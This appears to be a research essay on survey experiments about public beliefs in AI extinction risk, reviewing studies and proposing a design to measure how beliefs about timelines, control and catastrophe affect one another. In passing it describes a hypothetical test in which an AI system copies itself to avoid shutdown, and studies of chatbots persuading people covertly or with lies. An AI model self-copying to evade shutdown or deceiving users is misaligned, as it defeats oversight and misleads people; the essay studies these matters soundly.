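On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

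About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if we use the midpoints. That makes the change look larger than it was, since 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times and the average rose by only about 6 points. The changes varied with how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

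| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The natural explanation is that newcomers heard arguments the others had already taken into account. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just been surprised by an argument might have said they had known little beforehand. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

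Before the event, attendees' familiarity did not correlate significantly with their risk estimates, whereas among Field's experts, those with more familiarity were more worried. The difference may be due to who chose to attend, just as who chooses to reply can distort correlations in a survey.

The study had no control group, so we don't know how much answers would have changed after a lecture on something else. People may also have felt some pressure to report more worry after a talk that argued for it, although the poll was anonymous. Soares had a stake in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

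This wouldn't have been a test of spillover even with a control group. The audience could have changed their minds about how fast AI is improving, whether it will have its own goals, and whether training on human writing helps it understand human values, but the survey had no questions about these cruxes. Besides the probability, it covered people's confidence in their answer and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed that it should be a priority rose from 73% to 85%, but Soares's case for the danger is also a direct case for giving it priority, so the rise may not be spillover.

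### Does worry about extinction affect worry about present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

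The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. "Capability" is how likely people thought it was that AI would cause a harm, or could cause it. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Belief | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target:** capability for existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<.01) | | +0.25 (.01) |
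| | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (.25) |
| **Non-target:** capability for immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<.01) | | +0.12 (.22) |
| | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (.56) |
| **Non-target:** likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 (.37) | +0.07 (.71) |
| **Non-target:** impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 (.051) | +0.11 (.67) |

Hoes and Gilardi find no consistent evidence of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this for individuals but points out that institutions could still shift their funding and attention.

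On the five-point capability scale, the effect on ratings of immediate harms was 64% as large as the effect on ratings of existential harms in the first study and 48% as large in the third. These shares are much larger than in Coppock and Green's op-ed experiments, though the 48% figure is uncertain. But people may not have inferred one danger from the other. A headline about AI escaping human control also makes AI sound powerful, and people who think AI is powerful will rate it as more capable of any kind of harm. The likelihood ratings, which depend less on how powerful AI seems, hardly changed in the third study.

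Beliefs about existential and immediate risks are also both conclusions, and people don't usually infer either from the other. The experiments therefore show little about whether people reason from cruxes to an overall estimate. Some participants did read headlines about immediate risks, and the data are public, so someone could check for the opposite effect, whether those headlines raise worry about extinction.

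### Changing timelines, or trying to

Timelines are a crux that researchers can vary precisely by changing one date. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group received no timeline. The total sample was 2,440, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

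According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates had little effect on the belief they targeted, which was when people expected job losses. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation didn't change either. As in Field's experiment, these policy results can't show that timelines are irrelevant to people's other views, because few people seem to have adopted a new timeline.

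Worry about losing a job to automation rose slightly when Menon and Zhang combined the three groups. Taken separately, only the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group, perhaps because people found that date more believable. If worry rose while expected dates stayed the same, timelines can't have caused the rise. The texts also reported expert predictions that AI would replace software engineers, teachers and nurses, which could worry a reader whatever the date.

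AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closer to testing whether people infer a conclusion from a premise. In four informal polls, researchers asked roughly 570 Americans to estimate the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. Ten of the arguments were about risks, such as AI developing too fast for society to respond. The eleventh was a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

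In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 points. The music argument was less effective than most at raising estimates, but people found it more compelling than most. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it.

AI Impacts didn't ask whether people believed the premise before and after reading the argument. A reader whose estimate of extinction risk stayed at 10% may have rejected the claim that AI will develop too fast, or accepted it and seen no connection with extinction. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether arguing about a crux is worthwhile.

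The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but participants' estimates averaged 24% before they read anything. A commenter suggested that people moved towards the experts' figure. If so, they were responding to evidence about the conclusion rather than about a premise, and it would have been useful to know whether they also became less worried about control.

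### One treatment for each crux

No published experiment appears to have changed one crux about AI risk and separately measured its effect on the other cruxes and the bottom-line estimate. A suitable experiment could have four randomly assigned groups:

| Group | Treatment | Target belief | Non-target beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Evidence about how fast AI is improving | When AGI will arrive | Control, catastrophe |
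| Control | Evidence about whether engineers can correct or shut down AI systems | How hard AI is to control | Timelines, catastrophe |
| Catastrophe | Forecasters' estimates, without their reasons | Chance of catastrophe | Timelines, control |
| Comparison | An unrelated topic | None | All three |

The control group tests forward inference and the catastrophe group tests reverse inference. Researchers need both because people may reason in both directions. Suppose a change in control beliefs passes on a fraction b to catastrophe beliefs, which pass a fraction c back. If a treatment initially changes control by u, the final changes are

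change in control = u / (1 − bc)

change in catastrophe = bu / (1 − bc)

The change in catastrophe divided by the change in control is b, whatever c is. If b and c are both .3, an initial change of 1 in control grows to 1.10 through feedback, and catastrophe changes by .33, which is 30% of 1.10. In the catastrophe group, the change in control divided by the change in catastrophe is c. Feedback invalidates the conditional independence tests used on a single survey, but an experiment can still measure inference in each direction.

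Researchers should measure each belief in several ways and take the first measurements a few weeks before the treatment, in what looks like a separate survey. This limits the effects of respondents' answering habits and their wish to look consistent.

The survey also needs questions whose answers the treatments shouldn't affect, such as how likely an asteroid impact is and how useful AI is for diagnosing cancer. If those answers change, the treatments may have changed people's mood or general feeling about AI.

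Finally, researchers should ask all the questions again after about a month, because a spillover that appears only in the first few minutes could be due to a passing mood.

### The exclusion restriction

To estimate how much of a change in one belief passes to another, researchers divide the spillover by the first-stage effect:

transmission = effect on the non-target belief / effect on the target belief

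If the treatment raises worry about control by 0.3 standard deviations and estimates of catastrophe by 0.09, transmission is 0.09/0.3, or 0.3. This estimate is valid only if the treatment affects the non-target belief solely through the target belief, an assumption called the exclusion restriction.

Suppose the treatment describes a test in which an AI system copied itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. A reader may conclude that AI is hard to control and therefore more likely to cause a catastrophe. But she may also be surprised that AI can do this, decide that AGI is closer than she thought, and expect a catastrophe because governments won't be ready. If her change in timelines accounts for 0.06 of the 0.09 increase in her belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, only 0.03 came from her view of control. The true transmission is 0.1, but researchers who attribute the whole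 increase to her view of control would report 0.3.

An estimate of how much one belief affects another is biased if the treatment meant to change the first belief also changes the second directly. This bias is larger when the treatment has only a small effect on the first belief. For example, a direct effect of 0.03 on belief in catastrophe adds 0.1 to the estimate if the treatment changes the first belief by 0.3, and 0.3 if it changes the first belief by only 0.1.

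A frightening message could also change both how large people think AI risk is and whether they support a pause in AI development, even if nobody inferred the second from the first. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans received messages about existential risk with different emotional appeals. Fear was important for both attitudes.

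The best protection is a narrow treatment. For example, both groups could read about the same AI system and its abilities, but one group would read that engineers fixed a safety problem, and the other that they couldn't fix one. The groups would then learn similar things about AI's abilities and differ mainly in what they learn about whether people can control it. Menon and Zhang's texts come close to this for timelines, because the 2026 and 2060 groups can be compared with each other instead of with the control group.

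Researchers can't prove that the exclusion restriction holds, but they can look for signs that it doesn't. One check is to treat people who are already certain that AI is uncontrollable. The treatment can't make them much more worried about control, so if their estimates of catastrophe still rise, the treatment must be affecting those estimates in another way. Another check is to use two different treatments for the same crux, such as a laboratory result and a historical comparison. If only one has side effects, the two estimates of transmission should differ.

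A third check uses people's own conditional forecasts. Suppose two participants both become 20 points more confident that AI will be hard to control. Before the treatment, one gave catastrophe a 40% chance if control is hard and 2% if it isn't, so her estimate should rise by about 7.6 points. The other gave it 5% in both cases, so his shouldn't change. If both estimates rise by the same amount, general alarm is a better explanation than inference. Asking for conditional forecasts may encourage people to be consistent, so researchers could ask only half the sample for them.

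### How many people would it take?

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the .05 level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If the first-stage effect and transmission are both 0.3, the spillover is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations. Each group then needs 15.7 / 0.09², or about 1,940 people.

Adjusting for people's earlier answers greatly reduces the sample size needed, because those answers explain much of the variation in later ones. If earlier and later answers correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies that size by 1 − r². A correlation of .8 reduces it to 36% of the original, or about 700 people per group and 2,800 across all four groups.

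That correlation is hard to reach with single questions. If each question has a reliability of .4, a scale needs six of them to reach a reliability of .8, and scores from two occasions can't correlate above .8 unless the same errors recur. At a correlation of .7, each group needs about 990 people. The experiment also tests six possible spillovers (two from each of the three treatments), and a simple correction for multiple tests raises the number needed per group from 700 to about 1,080.

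These samples are large enough to detect a spillover but not to measure its size precisely. With 700 people per group, the 95% interval for transmission would run from roughly .1 to .5, so the connection could be weak or strong. Narrowing the interval to between .2 and .4 would take about 3,100 people per group.

A design that shifts each belief in both directions needs fewer participants. One group gets evidence that AI is hard to control, and another gets evidence that it is easy to control. If each treatment changes the belief by 0.3, the two groups end up 0.6 apart on control and 0.18 apart on catastrophe. That needs only a quarter as many people, or about 175 per group with good earlier measurements. However, one set of treatments is alarming and the other reassuring, which also doubles the effect of mood and makes the unrelated items even more important.

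A factorial design can also reduce the number of participants needed. Researchers randomise several treatments independently, so each participant contributes to several comparisons. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment on economic beliefs, combines three video conditions with two other treatments that have two conditions each, and planned for 1,500 participants. Its outcomes include expectations about jobs and support for AI regulation, but not beliefs about extinction or control. Factorial designs are less suitable for testing whether people infer one belief from another if one treatment changes how they respond to the next. For example, evidence about control may seem more urgent after evidence about short timelines.

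Recruiting experts would be difficult at any of these sizes. At Field's response rate of about 10%, two groups of 700 would require about 14,000 invitations. Members of the public are much easier to recruit, but many have not thought about these cruxes, so they may make connections that experts made long ago, or miss others that experts find obvious. Machine learning students might be a good compromise. In any group, the estimate mostly describes the people the treatment persuaded.

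### Conversations with a chatbot

Field's short texts and Menon and Zhang's dates barely changed people's beliefs, so the experiment needs a stronger treatment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows that a chatbot can provide one. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

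The eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. The corresponding changes on a yes/no question about the policy were 1 and 21 percentage points. If a second belief moves 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in the targeted belief, and earlier answers correlate with later ones at 0.8, an experiment that changes the targeted belief by 0.36 standard deviations would need about 490 people per group to detect the change in the second. An experiment that changes it by 0.034 would need more than 54,000 per group.

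Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This limitation doesn't matter for a test of spillover, which only requires that volunteers change their minds. It is uncertain whether chatbots would change views on AI control as much as views on economic policy, because people may know and care less about AI control, or may distrust what an AI tells them about AI.

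In British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with an AI model changed political opinions 41% to 52% more than static messages from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

Because of this fading, the delayed follow-up needs a much larger sample. If 40% of a first-stage effect of 0.3 standard deviations remains after a month, the groups differ by only 0.12 standard deviations on the target belief. If the same share of that difference carries over to another belief as before, the spillover is 0.036 standard deviations, which takes about 4,400 people per group to detect even with good earlier measurements. A smaller study could still use the follow-up to measure how long the change in the target belief lasts, but it could not show that a spillover has disappeared.

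A conversation with a chatbot is harder to keep to one subject than a written text. A participant may ask how soon dangerous systems will arrive, and the chatbot's answer then becomes a second treatment. Researchers can instruct the chatbot to stay on the subject of control and check the transcripts for how often it did. They shouldn't drop the conversations that went off topic, because people who ask about timelines probably differ from those who don't, and excluding them would make the groups no longer comparable.

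A chatbot used to change people's beliefs about AI also shows them what AI can do. Someone who has never used a recent model might expect advanced AI sooner after talking to one for ten minutes about anything. The comparison group should therefore talk to the same model for the same amount of time about a different topic, as the control group did in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs.

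Using an AI model to change people's beliefs may also change their trust in AI. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people whom a model had argued into a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than people whom it had argued out of one. Trust in AI could easily affect someone's estimate of AI risk, so the direction of the argument may influence that estimate even if the targeted belief doesn't change. Researchers could measure trust in AI as well, or have some participants read the same evidence in a text by a human expert.

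They could also borrow a question from *Just the Facts*, which asked participants before the treatment whether friends and family shared their belief. If people adopt their views on AI risk as a set from colleagues, spillover should be weaker among people whose colleagues mostly agree with one another about AI than among people who formed their views alone.

### Accurate information and debriefing

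Researchers who try to change thousands of people's minds about a possible catastrophe must not mislead them, but they can get a large effect without false claims. In *Just the Facts*, conversations limited to facts and counterarguments still reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, or 0.57 standard deviations. The effect may be smaller for AI, where the evidence is less one-sided.

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. An experiment on AI risk should therefore include the same instruction, and someone who knows the subject should check a sample of the conversations.

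Accurate information can still mislead if it is selective. A chatbot could truthfully describe only the safety tests that AI systems failed, or only those they passed. Researchers could also tell one group only the concerned participants' final median from the 2023 forecasting project, and another group only the skeptics'. People in the experiment should know from the start that they may see only one side. This warning needn't ruin the experiment, since the most effective conversation Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested was openly persuasive.

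In the debriefing, all participants should get the evidence and forecasts they didn't see. It would be kinder to debrief them immediately, but researchers who want to know whether the effects last have to wait until after the follow-up. One compromise is to debrief a random half of the participants on the first day and give the one-month survey only to the other half, though this makes the follow-up sample smaller.

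Debriefing will probably work, because Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Researchers could ask about all the beliefs again after the debriefing. If the other side's evidence about control returns a participant's view of control to where it started, but her estimate of the chance of catastrophe stays high, she may have found other reasons for that estimate in the meantime.
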